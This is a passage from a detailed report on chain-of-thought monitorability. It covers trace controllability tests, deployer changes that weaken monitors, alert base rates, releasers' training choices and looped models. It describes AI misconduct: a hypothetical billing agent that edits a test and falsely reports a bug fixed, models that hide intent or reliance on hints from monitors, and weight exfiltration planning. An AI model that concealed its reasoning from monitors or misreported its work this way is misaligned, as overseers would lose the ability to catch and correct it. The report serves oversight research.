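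Guan and colleagues prefer to measure monitorability for a related reason. They consider full faithfulness stricter than monitoring requires and hard or impossible to measure. For example, a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4. Its trace is then not completely faithful, but any monitor that can multiply can still follow it. This argument holds only for gaps the monitor can fill. If the purchasing agent leaves out the finance director's preference, a monitor without access to the note cannot infer it.

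### How far a model can control its trace

Controllability is a model's ability to deliberately shape its own reasoning text. Researchers measure it because a model with little control would find it harder to leave out something incriminating. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced CoT-Control, a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a benchmark question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of traces that follow the instruction.

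The 13 models that OpenAI tested scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues tested open models including gpt-oss, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, and also found that models follow instructions far less reliably in their reasoning than in their answers.

In research for the evaluation organisation METR, Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) found that two gpt-oss and two Qwen3 models scored an average of 2.9 percent on part of CoT-Control. Some instructions were easier to follow than others. For example, gpt-oss-20b solved a problem about Heisenberg's uncertainty principle without using the word "uncertainty".

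Training can raise or lower controllability. The score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on maths. OpenAI also found that models had less control when they reasoned for longer. But the scores of its own flagship models rose, from 2.6 percent for GPT-5 to 6.0 percent for GPT-5.1 and 15.4 percent for GPT-5.2. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that OpenAI seemed unsure why.

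Van Deventer and colleagues found that part of models' apparent inability to follow instructions about their reasoning comes from how they begin. Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with the word "Okay" more than 99 percent of the time, even when told to write in capitals or number its first sentence, and it rarely recovers from the wrong start. When the researchers blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as opening words, average compliance rose from 8 to 25 percent. Adding an example of a compliant trace to the prompt raised it to 49 percent. The results for OLMo-3.1-32B were similar. GLM-5.2 complied about half the time without either change.

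These percentages come from a different mix of tasks than OpenAI's, so the two sets aren't directly comparable. They still make low scores on CoT-Control less reassuring, because a model that can't start its reasoning in capitals may be able to leave out one fact halfway through.

It also isn't clear that models with more control over their traces are harder to monitor. Across twelve models, Van Deventer and colleagues found that models better at adding text or changing its style were often easier to monitor, while those better at avoiding words were sometimes harder. On the physics process test, the correlations with monitorability were between 0.29 and 0.74 for adding text or changing style, −0.55 for omitting a word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. Twelve models are too few to establish a pattern, especially as many had nearly identical monitorability scores. But for a deployer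 comparing models, how well each can omit things is probably more useful than a single controllability score.

Low controllability is also a problem for deployers. A company might tell its agent never to write customers' names in its reasoning, or to reason in French so that local staff can check it. Current models will often fail to follow both instructions. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian's examples, gpt-oss-120b wrote that it should reason in French but continued in English.

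### What deployers change themselves

Test results apply to a model as the testers ran it, and deployers often run it differently. The simplest change is to lower the reasoning effort, which saves money and time but tends to make traces less monitorable. In both OpenAI's and Nishimura-Gasparian's tests, it also tended to make them more controllable. If a company switches an agent to a short-reasoning mode, its monitor will probably miss more, even with the same model and monitor.

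OpenAI found a partial remedy. After the model finishes, the deployer can ask it a follow-up question, such as whether it used a hint meaningfully, and give the monitor both the original and the new reasoning. This helped most at low reasoning effort. The monitor gained less when it saw only the model's reply to the question, so getting the full benefit requires keeping the new reasoning too. The results are preliminary, but the method adds no computation to runs without follow-up questions.

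Fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the deployer's own examples, can change the trace more deeply. Nishimura-Gasparian fine-tuned the two gpt-oss and two Qwen3 models on 240 examples each, in which the reasoning followed instructions such as writing in capitals or omitting commas. Average controllability on CoT-Control, which uses mostly different instructions, rose from 2.9 to 8.8 percent. The gains were larger for gpt-oss than for Qwen3.

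A company is unlikely to train a model to write its reasoning in capitals, but it might well edit its training examples to remove customers' names, complaints about the task or embarrassing mistakes. That would also teach the model to leave things out. A dataset of 240 examples is small by the standards of commercial fine-tuning. Nishimura-Gasparian left the question of whether such training would make a monitor miss more for later work.

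Deployers can also distil a model, by training a smaller one on its output, or quantise it, by storing its weights at lower precision so that it needs less memory. Either way, the deployer runs a model that differs from the one the releaser tested. The small Qwen model in OpenAI's comparison is distilled, but the comparison doesn't include the same model before distillation, so it can't isolate the effect of distillation.

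A deployer who runs the weights also has some control over the trace. In experiments by Van Deventer and colleagues, supplying even one suitable opening word substantially improved compliance. A company that wants Spanish traces could start each one with a few words of Spanish, which would probably work better than asking the model to reason in Spanish.

After any of these changes, a deployer can repeat some of the tests. Guan and colleagues have published most of OpenAI's datasets and the code for the metric, and Emmons and colleagues have published their grader's prompt. Running the grader on a few hundred traces before and after fine-tuning would take little compute and would reveal a serious loss of legibility, but not a tendency to omit hints from the traces.

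### From a score to a queue of alerts

Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs a month and misbehave in 0.1 percent of them, or 100 runs. Its monitor detects 80 percent of the bad runs, so it catches 80 and misses 20. It also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 99,900 good runs, which adds 999 alerts. Of the 1,079 total alerts, only 7.4 percent correctly identify misbehavior.

The result depends heavily on how common misbehaviour is:

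| Tasks with misbehaviour | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 200 | 990 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 999 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 8 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.8% |

When a model misbehaves less often, a larger share of the monitor's alerts are false, so the monitor looks worse even though it is as accurate as before. Reviewers who find one real case in every 126 alerts may stop reading them carefully.

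g-mean² conceals this problem. The monitor in the example would score 0.80 × 0.99 = 0.79. A monitor with the two rates swapped, so that it detects 99 percent of bad runs and wrongly flags 20 percent of good ones, would get exactly the same score. In the 0.1 percent case it would catch 19 more bad runs and raise 19,980 false alarms instead of 999. A deployer choosing a monitor needs to see the two rates separately, and for rare misbehaviour the false alarm rate usually matters more. To make half the alerts real, the company would have to cut false alarms from 1 percent to 0.08 percent while still catching 80 bad runs.

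A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If the company sends every alert to a stronger model, and that model keeps 90 percent of the real cases and dismisses 90 percent of the false ones, reviewers get 72 real cases and about 100 false alarms. The stronger model reads only about 1,100 traces instead of 100,000. It may do less well in practice, because a harmless trace that misled one model is more likely than most to mislead another.

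The second check can't catch the 20 bad runs that the first monitor missed, and the company will struggle to learn that they exist. They are among the 98,921 runs with no alert. If staff read 500 of those at random, they would have about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one bad run.

Planted cases make the detection rate much easier to measure. The company could copy some old tasks into a test environment, add a misleading note or a test that can't be passed honestly, and keep the runs in which the agent misbehaves. If the monitor catches 40 of 50 such runs, its detection rate for that kind of misbehaviour is probably between 67 and 89 percent. The company would have to repeat this for each kind of misbehaviour it cares about, and again whenever it changes the model, the reasoning effort or the monitor.

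## Why open-weight releasers keep reasoning readable

Releasers give several reasons for keeping reasoning readable, but they seldom mention monitoring by deployers. OpenAI mentioned it for gpt-oss. DeepSeek wanted traces that people would like reading, and Mistral wanted traces that regulated customers could audit. Thinking Machines tested how looping affects monitoring, but it offered its experimental model to researchers.

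Much of the readability took no extra effort from releasers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes written reasoning as purely a way to make models smarter that happened to be very good for safety. A model that has learned from human writing starts out reasoning in human language. Its releaser has to decide whether to keep that reasoning readable only if training begins to garble the text, as happened at DeepSeek, or if a design that needs less text looks attractive.

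### DeepSeek-R1 and the language reward

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, without first training it on worked examples of reasoning. The training rewarded correct answers and the right format. R1-Zero became very good at maths, but its traces were hard to read and often mixed languages.

For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for sticking to one language:

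language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the trace

If the question is in English and the trace has 400 English words and 100 Chinese ones, the language reward is 0.8. DeepSeek added this to the reward for the answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point, the mixed trace earns 1.8 when its answer is correct, while an all-English trace earns 2 with a correct answer and 1 with a wrong one. The model therefore learns to prefer English, but not when that would make its answer wrong.

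DeepSeek's technical report says that the reward slightly reduced performance. In a later experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language stable during training, while maths scores stayed about the same and coding scores fell a little. DeepSeek said it accepted the loss because people prefer traces they can read. It did not mention monitoring as a reason.

The reward also doesn't encourage honesty. If the billing agent from the first section had written only "rounding fixed, all tests pass", its trace would have received the same full score for English as the trace in which it admitted the deception.

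Another part of R1's training may have made its traces less useful to a monitor. In the last stage, DeepSeek used a reward model (a model that scores outputs during training) to discourage harmful content in both the trace and the answer. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when the company penalised a model for "bad thoughts" about exploiting flaws in its tasks, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. DeepSeek was targeting harmful content rather than cheating, so the result may not apply to R1, but R1 could have learned to leave some things out of its traces while still writing readable English.

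DeepSeek probably had a commercial use for readable traces too. It used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning traces, to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and R1's licence lets other companies train on its output. Any language model can learn from text, but a trace made of R1's internal vectors would be hard to use to train a Llama model, whose vectors have a different length and meaning. This motive is an inference, but it would give a releaser a reason to keep traces in text even if no customer monitored them.

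### gpt-oss and the absence of direct pressure

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, published in August 2025, comes closest to the motive this reference is testing. OpenAI wrote that it had put no direct optimisation pressure on the reasoning of either model. It hoped this would let developers build trace monitors into their own projects and help researchers study monitorability.

Direct pressure means the reward depends on what the trace contains. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test twice and admits it only in the first trace. Both runs get the same reward if it is based only on the test result. But if the reward subtracts a point for mentioning cheating, the second run scores higher, and the model learns not to mention cheating.

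Rewarding correct answers can erode plain language in reasoning traces even without direct pressure on the traces, as Korbak and colleagues warned. OpenAI's promise therefore rules out one well-documented cause of misleading traces, but doesn't guarantee that the traces are complete.

The model card doesn't show that customers had asked for monitorable traces. In March 2025, five months before gpt-oss, OpenAI had already recommended that developers of frontier models avoid putting strong pressure on the models' traces. It was thinking about monitoring its own models. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI applied an existing research policy to its open models and then described the benefit to deployers.

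OpenAI's guide for developers gives two purposes for the raw trace: analysis and safety research by the people who run the model, and tool use, since gpt-oss can call tools in the middle of its reasoning. Tool use would give OpenAI a reason to pass the reasoning back to the model even if nobody monitored it. The guide also notes that OpenAI's hosted models don't offer raw traces through the Chat Completions API, so OpenAI was willing to give deployers full traces from the models whose traces it couldn't hide anyway, but withheld them from its paying API customers.

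### Magistral and regulated customers

Mistral, a French company, released its Magistral reasoning models in June 2025. Magistral Small has open weights, while the stronger Magistral Medium was available only as a service. Mistral promised customers in law, finance, healthcare and government that they could trace every conclusion back through its logical steps for compliance purposes.

This reason comes from customers' needs, but auditing a decision differs from monitoring. An auditor usually opens one file after a complaint. For example, if a bank's model turns down a loan and its trace cites the applicant's income and existing debts, the auditor can check those figures against the application and check the arithmetic. A trace monitor would have to read every application and also notice if something improper had influenced the result.

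The auditor has a problem with unfaithful traces as well. If the applicant's postcode tipped the decision and the model never mentioned it, the logical steps will look complete. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it had used in only 39 to 75 percent of cases, depending on the experiment, and Mistral's training contained nothing that would obviously prevent the same problem:

| What Mistral rewarded | Points |
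|---|---|
| A correct answer | 0.9 |
| The right format, with the reasoning between tags | 0.1 |
| The same language in the problem, trace and answer | 0.1 |
| Excessive length | A penalty of up to 0.1 |

Mistral trained Magistral Medium to reason in the user's language by translating a tenth of its English problems into six other languages and rewarding the model when a classifier found that the problem, reasoning and answer were all in the same language. On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model scored 73.6 percent in English and between 4.3 and 9.9 points less in the other languages. The model may be worse at maths in languages such as Italian or Chinese, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the language reward lowers scores.

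Magistral's training supports Mistral's claim that customers can read the reasoning in their own language. It gives much less support to the claim that they can trace every conclusion, because no reward checked whether the stated steps had produced the answer. The announcement suggests that Mistral expected auditability to attract customers, but it doesn't show whether customers had asked for it or chose Magistral because of it.

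### Training steps with other aims

Most of what determines how a trace reads happens in ordinary training steps that releasers adopt for other reasons.

| Step | Usual aim | Possible effect on a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on human text | General ability | Makes ordinary language the default |
| Imitating selected traces | A good starting point for reinforcement learning | Makes traces tidier, but may remove revealing passages |
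| Distillation from another model | Cheaper or broader ability | Passes on the other model's habits, good or bad |
| Format and language rewards | Output that software can parse and people can read | Makes the trace easier to find and understand |
| Length penalties | Lower cost and faster answers | Removes repetition, and possibly evidence |
| Reward models that score the trace | Helpful and harmless output | May teach the model to hide things |

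Alibaba's selection of traces for Qwen3 shows how hard the effect can be to predict. Before reinforcement learning, Alibaba trained Qwen3 to imitate long traces, after removing those with incomprehensible text, apparent guesswork or a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer. The billing agent's run has such a mismatch, since the trace admits that the bug remains and the answer reports it fixed. Leaving out examples like this gives the model less practice at lying to users, which helps a monitor. But the model also gets less practice at revealing a lie in its trace, so any lies it still tells could be harder to catch.

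MiniMax trained the reasoning of its M1 model heavily against a reward model. The reward model favoured long outputs, so M1 learned to write more, and MiniMax had to keep recalibrating the reward model during training. M1's traces were long partly because length was rewarded, so their length was a poor sign of how much useful reasoning they contained.

Zhipu trained three specialist versions of GLM-4.5, for reasoning, general chat and agents, then distilled them into one model. That model may therefore have learned to write its traces for maths problems and for agent tasks from different specialists. A deployer who finds the maths traces clear and complete still needs to test the agent traces.

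Moonshot penalised length so strongly in Kimi K2, which wasn't a full reasoning model, that its reasoning ran to a paragraph at most. Length penalties are a danger for monitoring because the model may cut the text that would reveal cheating. If two runs pass the same test, one with a 900-word trace that includes "I'll change the expected value" and one with a 600-word trace that leaves it out, a length penalty favours the shorter trace, even though the reward has nothing to do with cheating.

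Technical reports from the past year describe similar steps. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on V3.2 lists a length penalty and a language-consistency reward for reasoning and agent tasks, so DeepSeek kept using the language-consistency reward after R1. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, by alternating between phases with a limited token budget and phases in which the model could write freely. This cut its output by 25 to 30 percent with little effect on performance. Moonshot also reported that the traces contained fewer repeated checks and mechanical calculations, most of which are probably unnecessary for monitoring.

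Xiaomi used on-policy distillation for MiMo-V2-Flash, and Zhipu used it for GLM-5. In this method, the student model writes its own trace, and a teacher model scores each token by how likely the teacher would be to write it. The student gradually takes on the teacher's style of reasoning. Xiaomi wanted to combine the skills of several specialist teachers, while Zhipu wanted to stop the model from forgetting earlier training. Neither aim concerns monitoring, but if the teacher habitually takes shortcuts without mentioning them in its trace, the student may learn to do the same.

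OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies the side effects of such steps using two rough measures: how much a model can do without a trace, and how well it can control what its trace contains. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase that control. Better pretraining and some architecture changes increase what a model can do without a trace. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent, although it calls both measures imperfect proxies.

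The effect of pretraining matters because no releaser wants to give up better pretraining. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence from several sources and finds that models with lower perplexity can consistently do more without written reasoning. These models also tend to be larger, so the correlation alone can't show whether the cause is better prediction or greater size. Either way, a releaser who does nothing to the traces may still produce a model that needs them less.

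### How Inkling 2 Mini loops

Looped models make the conflict between capability and readable reasoning more visible because the extra computation is part of their design. The technique came from research with other goals. *Abliterating a loop* traces it through two models, Huginn and Ouro. Huginn repeats a block of layers a variable number of times, and its developers wanted it to think for longer without needing special training examples of long reasoning. The Chinese company ByteDance built looping into Ouro's pretraining to get more ability out of a fixed number of parameters.

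Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini on 20 November 2026. *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) gives capability and efficiency as the reasons for looping, since the model applies more reasoning to each token and reaches the right answer with fewer tokens, especially in agentic coding.

The model's 24 layers give 48 layer applications because the middle 12 run three times. It uses only 3.4 billion of its 26.4 billion parameters for any one token. The repeats bring the total to 5.4 billion weight activations without adding anything to store. Constantin (2026) reports in *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* that a version without loops was slightly cheaper to train but needed 140 percent more computing in use to match the looped model.

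The approximation by Sheffield and colleagues from the first section gives a sense of how much hidden reasoning this allows. If the model's internal vectors had 8,192 numbers, its opaque serial depth for the full context of a million tokens would be:

48 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 4,272

That is less than the 5,160 calculated earlier for a hypothetical ordinary 60-layer model. The formula is for a standard transformer and ignores the step where Inkling chooses which parameters to use, so the result is only a rough guide. The result fits the argument in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* that a 32-layer model looped twice is not inherently harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once.

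### What Thinking Machines tested

Thinking Machines acknowledged in its announcement that looping lets the model reason for longer without writing its reasoning down, and that this matters to anyone who wants to oversee the model by reading its trace.

To measure the effect, it built a research model with a variable number of loops and released it alongside Inkling 2 Mini. Researchers can run the same weights with one, three, or more passes through the looped layers. This is more informative than comparing two separately trained models, which might differ for reasons unrelated to looping.

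| Test | What happened with more passes |
|---|---|
| Time horizon without a trace | Rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three |
| Serial reasoning | Kept improving up to ten passes, twice as many as in training |
| Length of the trace | Fell |
| Legibility of the trace | Stayed legible throughout |
| Agentic sabotage | Showed no upward trend |

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes about half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a person. Here the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and its time horizon was about 2.3 times as long with three passes as with one.

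A horizon of thirty-seven seconds is still short. Planning how to copy a model's weights to an outside server and cover the tracks would take a person far longer, so a model at this level would probably have to write much of the plan down. The billing agent's edit would take a person a few seconds, so the agent might not have needed its trace even with a single pass. A longer horizon changes little for everyday misbehaviour of this kind unless the model also becomes less likely to write things down.

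The shorter traces could be a sign that it does. Removing repeated arithmetic doesn't hurt a monitor, but if the missing text included the plan to misreport the bug, the monitor misses the case. The trace could be legible either way, so a monitor's detection rate at each number of passes would be a much better test.

The sabotage result also needs careful interpretation. These tests give an agent a chance to undermine its task covertly, and *20 ГБ и ноутбук* describes the outcome as no noticeable worsening on tests for hidden malicious behaviour. This eases the worry that extra hidden computation would make the model more inclined or better able to do damage. But a small model may be poor at sabotage however many passes it makes, and a larger looped model could give a different result.

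Comparing one pass with three may also exaggerate what looping adds. The research model trained with up to five passes, so it may perform worse with one than a model designed for a single pass, which would make the 16-second figure too low a baseline. The results also come from the research model, while deployers will mostly run Inkling 2 Mini. Constantin reports that Thinking Machines removed two-thirds of Inkling 2 Mini's experts (the groups of parameters it chooses between) during training, then retrained it on a trillion tokens from a larger Inkling model. OpenAI's study links model-generated data to greater control over the trace, so this retraining could affect monitoring independently of the loops.

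Thinking Machines ran all these tests on its own models. Outside measurements so far cover the amount of text better than its usefulness to a monitor. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026) found that Inkling 2 Mini wrote about 152,000 output tokens per task on the company's index, compared with 110,000 for Qwen3.8 27B, which had the same overall score. This is consistent with the finding that loops shorten traces, because the two models also differ in size and training. But a deployer who switches from Qwen to this looped model may still have more text to monitor.

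The variable-loop model also gives deployers a new way to move more of the reasoning out of the text without further training, which is to raise the number of passes. If it has the same layout as Inkling 2 Mini, ten passes would make 132 layer applications. With the same assumptions about vectors and context as before, its opaque serial depth would be about 11,700, still below the upper limit of 17,000 that Sheffield and colleagues found for open-weight models that reason in text.

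### Whose monitoring Thinking Machines had in mind

Thinking Machines is clearly concerned about monitoring, but it does not give monitoring by deployers as a reason for the design. The company defines monitoring as "our ability to oversee and understand what the model does", and says it is excited to offer looped models to researchers. It looped the model to improve performance, then checked whether the traces were still readable.

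The company's earlier statements also support this. When Thinking Machines announced the first Inkling in July 2026, it emphasised customisation, a broad range of abilities and a setting for how much the model thinks. Its *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists research, fine-tuning and integration as the purposes of releasing the weights. The company's interest in monitoring probably comes partly from its own staff. John Schulman of Thinking Machines endorsed the 2025 position paper described in the first section, which urged developers to consider how their design decisions affect monitorability.

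OpenAI may have made a similar choice because of its own safety plans. The news site The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's closed model Astra is looped, and that OpenAI limits the looping to keep the trace legible. *Abliterating a loop* advises treating the report of looping as a strong rumour, since OpenAI hasn't published the architecture. If the report is right, OpenAI gave up some capability or efficiency to keep the trace readable. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* points out that OpenAI's alignment strategy relies heavily on reading traces, so the company had a reason to limit looping even without requests from customers.

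Sheffield and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how much latent reasoning their architectures allow. Releasers of open weights can hardly avoid disclosing part of this, because anyone who runs the model needs to know how many layers it has and how often they repeat. But the weights don't show why the releaser chose those numbers, or whether it tried higher ones and rejected them because the traces got worse.

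### Nanbeige4.2-3B

Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small looped open-weight model from the AI lab of Boss Zhipin, a Chinese recruitment company. There is no documented sign that monitoring by deployers influenced its design, and the lab is not known to have run tests with different numbers of passes, as Thinking Machines did. This lack of documentation is weak evidence about the lab's motives, since a small team may care about readable traces without writing about them.

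Outsiders could fill part of the gap by giving Nanbeige4.2-3B short problems with reasoning switched off to find its time horizon, then running monitorability tests with reasoning switched on. Changing the number of passes would be less informative than it was for Thinking Machines' research model, unless Nanbeige4.2-3B was also trained with varying numbers of passes. Otherwise, a poor result with one pass might only mean that the model never learned to work with only one.

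The next version, Nanbeige4.5, may be harder to test. *Abliterating a loop* reports that it is already in training with a design that routes individual tokens. In Google's Mixture-of-Recursions, an earlier design of this type, each token gets its own number of passes. If Nanbeige4.5 works similarly, the amount of unwritten computation will vary from word to word in the trace, and a test at a fixed number of passes won't describe the model that deployers run. A monitor could still read the words, and a deployer with the weights could also record how many passes each one took. A sudden increase in passes before a short, bland sentence might be worth checking, though nobody has shown that it would indicate anything wrong.

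## Whether deployers' needs influence what releasers build

Releasers say almost nothing about monitoring by deployers, but such monitoring could still affect their designs, since customers' needs can shape a product even if its maker never mentions them. For that to happen, some deployers must rely on the trace, lose something if it becomes unreadable, and turn down an otherwise better model for that reason. The releaser must then notice that they turned it down and care enough to change the design.

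The link between deployers' needs and what releasers build is weak at nearly every step. Surveys don't show how many deployers monitor traces, those who do can partly replace the trace with other tools, and a releaser may never learn that a deployer turned down its model. Deployers probably give releasers a reason to keep traces looking sensible, but a much weaker reason to keep them informative enough for a monitor.

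### When a deployer would refuse a model

A deployer has reason to refuse an opaque model when

V > P + C

where V is the value of the trace, P is the saving on price and C is the value of the new model's better results, all over the same month. V counts only what the deployer can't get another way. It includes the losses that a trace monitor prevents and an action log wouldn't, plus the engineers' time that readable traces save, minus the cost of running the monitor and reviewing its alerts.

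All the figures in this table are invented:

| Per month | Chatbot operator | Regulated bank |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on price (P) | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Value of better results (C) | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| **Gain from the opaque model** | **$30,000** | **$10,000** |
| Losses that the trace monitor prevents | $500 | $30,000 |
| Engineers' time that traces save | $1,600 | $1,000 |
| Cost of monitoring and review | −$500 | −$7,000 |
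| **Value of the trace (V)** | **$1,600** | **$24,000** |

The operator switches to the new model without much thought, because 5,000 more of its million monthly chats would be settled without a person, saving $4 each. The bank refuses to switch because it uses an agent to prepare loan decisions, and its monitor prevents two serious errors a month that would cost $15,000 each.

But the bank's decision not to switch could easily change. It would switch if a better action log caught one of the two errors, because the trace would then be worth only $9,000. It would also switch if the new model still wrote a trace but the monitor caught a quarter less than before, because that would cost the bank $7,500. And if the bank had never set up a monitor, switching would cost it only the $1,000 of engineers' time.

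The bank also has to know what its trace is worth. It sees the saving on next month's bill, but it may never find out about an error that the monitor would have caught. Companies are therefore likely to undervalue their traces until they have a costly failure.

### What deployers need the text to do

Passing earlier reasoning back to the model requires only a reasoning field that the model can use. Users and engineers need reasoning written in ordinary language, and a trace monitor needs text that reveals what drove the model's behaviour.

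A deployer needs only one request to check for the reasoning field, and a few dozen traces to judge whether the text makes sense. Checking whether the text reveals what influences the model's decisions takes an experiment with planted influences, which most deployers probably won't run before choosing a model. Releasers will therefore hear quickly about missing fields and gibberish, but slowly, if at all, about readable traces that leave out the reason for a decision.

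Looped models can produce traces of this kind. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* reports tests on Ouro, ByteDance's family of small looped models, which normally make four passes through their layers but can make more. The researchers gave each model a question together with the user's guess, which was the correct answer, and told it not to reveal what drove its own answer. A second model then read the trace and judged whether it showed that the model had relied on the guess. A higher score means that the monitor detected more of this reliance. These are the results for the version with 1.4 billion parameters on the three subjects where scores fell:

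| Subject | Score with 4 passes | Score with 8 passes | Tokens with 4 passes | Tokens with 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% | 10,276 | 10,592 |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% | 7,082 | 7,432 |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% | 7,693 | 8,033 |

The model wrote slightly more text with eight passes, but the monitor found much less in it. In one logic puzzle, the model was told to use the guess and hide this from a monitor. Its trace mentioned the guess 22 times with four passes, 6 times with six passes and never with eight. The eight-pass trace is in ordinary English, so an agent framework would accept it, and an engineer skimming it probably would too.

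This was a harsh test, because the instructions asked for concealment and eight passes is twice Ouro's normal setting. Scores on the other five subjects stayed roughly level. The researchers also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models. When told to conceal the influence, it averaged 79 percent, while the others averaged between 66 and 79. The models differ in training as well as architecture, but the comparison gives a deployer no reason to reject a model just because it is looped. The deployer would have to test each new release and each change in the number of passes.

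### What reasoning in text costs

The comparison of Inkling 2 Mini with the equally high-scoring Qwen3.8 27B by Artificial Analysis also covers cost and time:

| Average per task | Inkling 2 Mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $0.59 | $3.53 |
| Time | 9.0 minutes | 38.2 minutes |
| Output tokens | 152,000 | 110,000 |

A company with 10,000 such tasks a month would save $29,400 by choosing Inkling. If it believed that looping made the trace worthless, refusing Inkling would make sense only if a useful trace were worth more than that to the company. But Inkling is cheaper even though it writes about 38 percent more text, so a model can be cheaper without writing less.

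Much of the price difference is unrelated to looping. Artificial Analysis estimates that Qwen uses about 2.8 times as much computing as Inkling. If prices followed computing exactly, Inkling would cost about $1.26 per task instead of $0.59. The comparison uses Thinking Machines' own prices, which it may have set low to attract customers at launch. Inkling also uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, while Qwen uses all of them.

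Thinking Machines' comparison of the model with and without loops is a better measure of what looping saves. The version without loops needed 140 percent more computing to run, so looping cut that computing by about 58 percent. According to Constantin, training the version without loops took only 7.5 percent less computing, a difference the looped model would soon make up if it answered millions of requests.

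Output tokens make up only 13 percent of Inkling's price. At $0.50 per million, 152,000 of them cost less than 8 cents. Most of the rest is presumably input, since an agent rereads its instructions, files and tool results at every step. Reasoning that is passed back to the model adds to this input, so the trace costs somewhat more than its output tokens alone, but removing it entirely might still save a deployer less than expected.

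Time is probably a stronger pressure for chat products, because a model writes its tokens one after another. If a chatbot reasons for 2,000 tokens at 100 tokens per second, the customer waits 20 seconds before the answer starts. The operator can cut the wait to two or three seconds by switching to a short-reasoning mode, but the shorter trace will usually be harder to monitor.

A small model that reasons at length is easier to monitor than a large one that reasons briefly, but the business magazine Inc. Russia notes that the extra reasoning can raise costs and slow down work for companies with millions of requests. A releaser that sees most customers choose the faster option will reasonably conclude that they want less text. Some may also want good traces, but their usage data won't show it.

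### What a deployer could use instead

The trace is less useful to a deployer if other tools can do the same job. OpenAI says a monitor can also use the model's actions and its activations, which are the numbers inside the network as it runs.

Action logs are the easier option. AAIF, a foundation that supports open software for AI agents, argues that the important event is often an agent's action rather than its answer, and that a useful record shows what the agent requested and what happened. Such a record would show an agent exporting customer data, but it probably wouldn't expose the billing agent, whose edit to a test looked like routine work. A company that relies on action logs would therefore probably miss some cases that a trace monitor would catch.

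An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. To build one for the billing agent, a company could collect runs in which an agent honestly reported a failure and runs in which it hid one, record the activations from both, and train the classifier to tell them apart. The method doesn't depend on written reasoning, so in principle it could also work on a model that reasoned entirely in vectors.

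Few deployers could build a good probe today. They would need access to the activations, which a company renting a model through an API normally doesn't have. They would also need examples of each kind of misbehaviour and a new probe for each new model. Even an accurate probe returns only a score, so a reviewer who sees 0.93 for deception still has to find out what the agent was hiding. Reading a legible trace is often the quickest way to do that.

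This could change, because the largest AI companies have reasons to develop probes for their own use. draganover notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond trace monitoring. If they publish methods that work, companies that run open-weight models can copy them, which will reduce the demand for readable traces.

Companies that mainly need reasons to show a customer or an auditor have an even cheaper substitute, which is to ask the model to explain its answer. The explanation may have little to do with how the model reached the answer, but the same can be true of a trace, and a company that has never tested its traces can't tell which is more accurate.

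### Serving software and new architectures

Deployers can adopt a new design only if their serving software can run it. Ouro, for instance, can vary the number of passes it makes for each token, but the researchers who tested it used vLLM, which doesn't support this feature, so every token went through all the passes. A deployer using the same software would get a working model but wouldn't save computation by skipping passes on easy tokens.

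Some looped models also need custom code to run. The instructions for Multilingual-Multimodal-NLP's *LoopCoder-V2*, an open coding model, use a setting that lets code from the model's repository run on the user's machine. A hobbyist may not mind, but a bank's security team might forbid it or insist on reviewing the code first.

Mistakes in such code can be hard to spot. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* describes how the Lithuanian company modified vLLM to repeat some middle layers of two Qwen3.8 models. In one check, 40 answers should have matched exactly, but only 13 did, because a counter had stuck after the loop and later layers stopped saving what they had computed from the text. Short answers still looked fine. The working patch was limited to contexts of 32,000 tokens, and the extra passes made neither model more accurate. Deployers probably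 can't get much from looping a model that wasn't trained for it, which leaves the choice of architecture with releasers.

A well-funded releaser can remove most of these obstacles by arranging support before launch. The first Inkling model had support in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp from the first day, according to Hugging Face. But the instructions in vLLM's *Inkling Small* specify a nightly build, a development version that many companies would avoid in production. A small lab may have to wait longer for support, or write the code itself.

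Looped models fit existing APIs because they still produce one token of text at a time. A model that reasoned in vectors would produce no reasoning text, so developers would have to change parsers, agent frameworks and logging tools. This gives releasers a reason to stay with text whether or not anyone monitors it. But developers would have to do most of that work only once, so this reason would weaken after the first popular model that reasons in vectors.

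### How a refusal reaches the releaser

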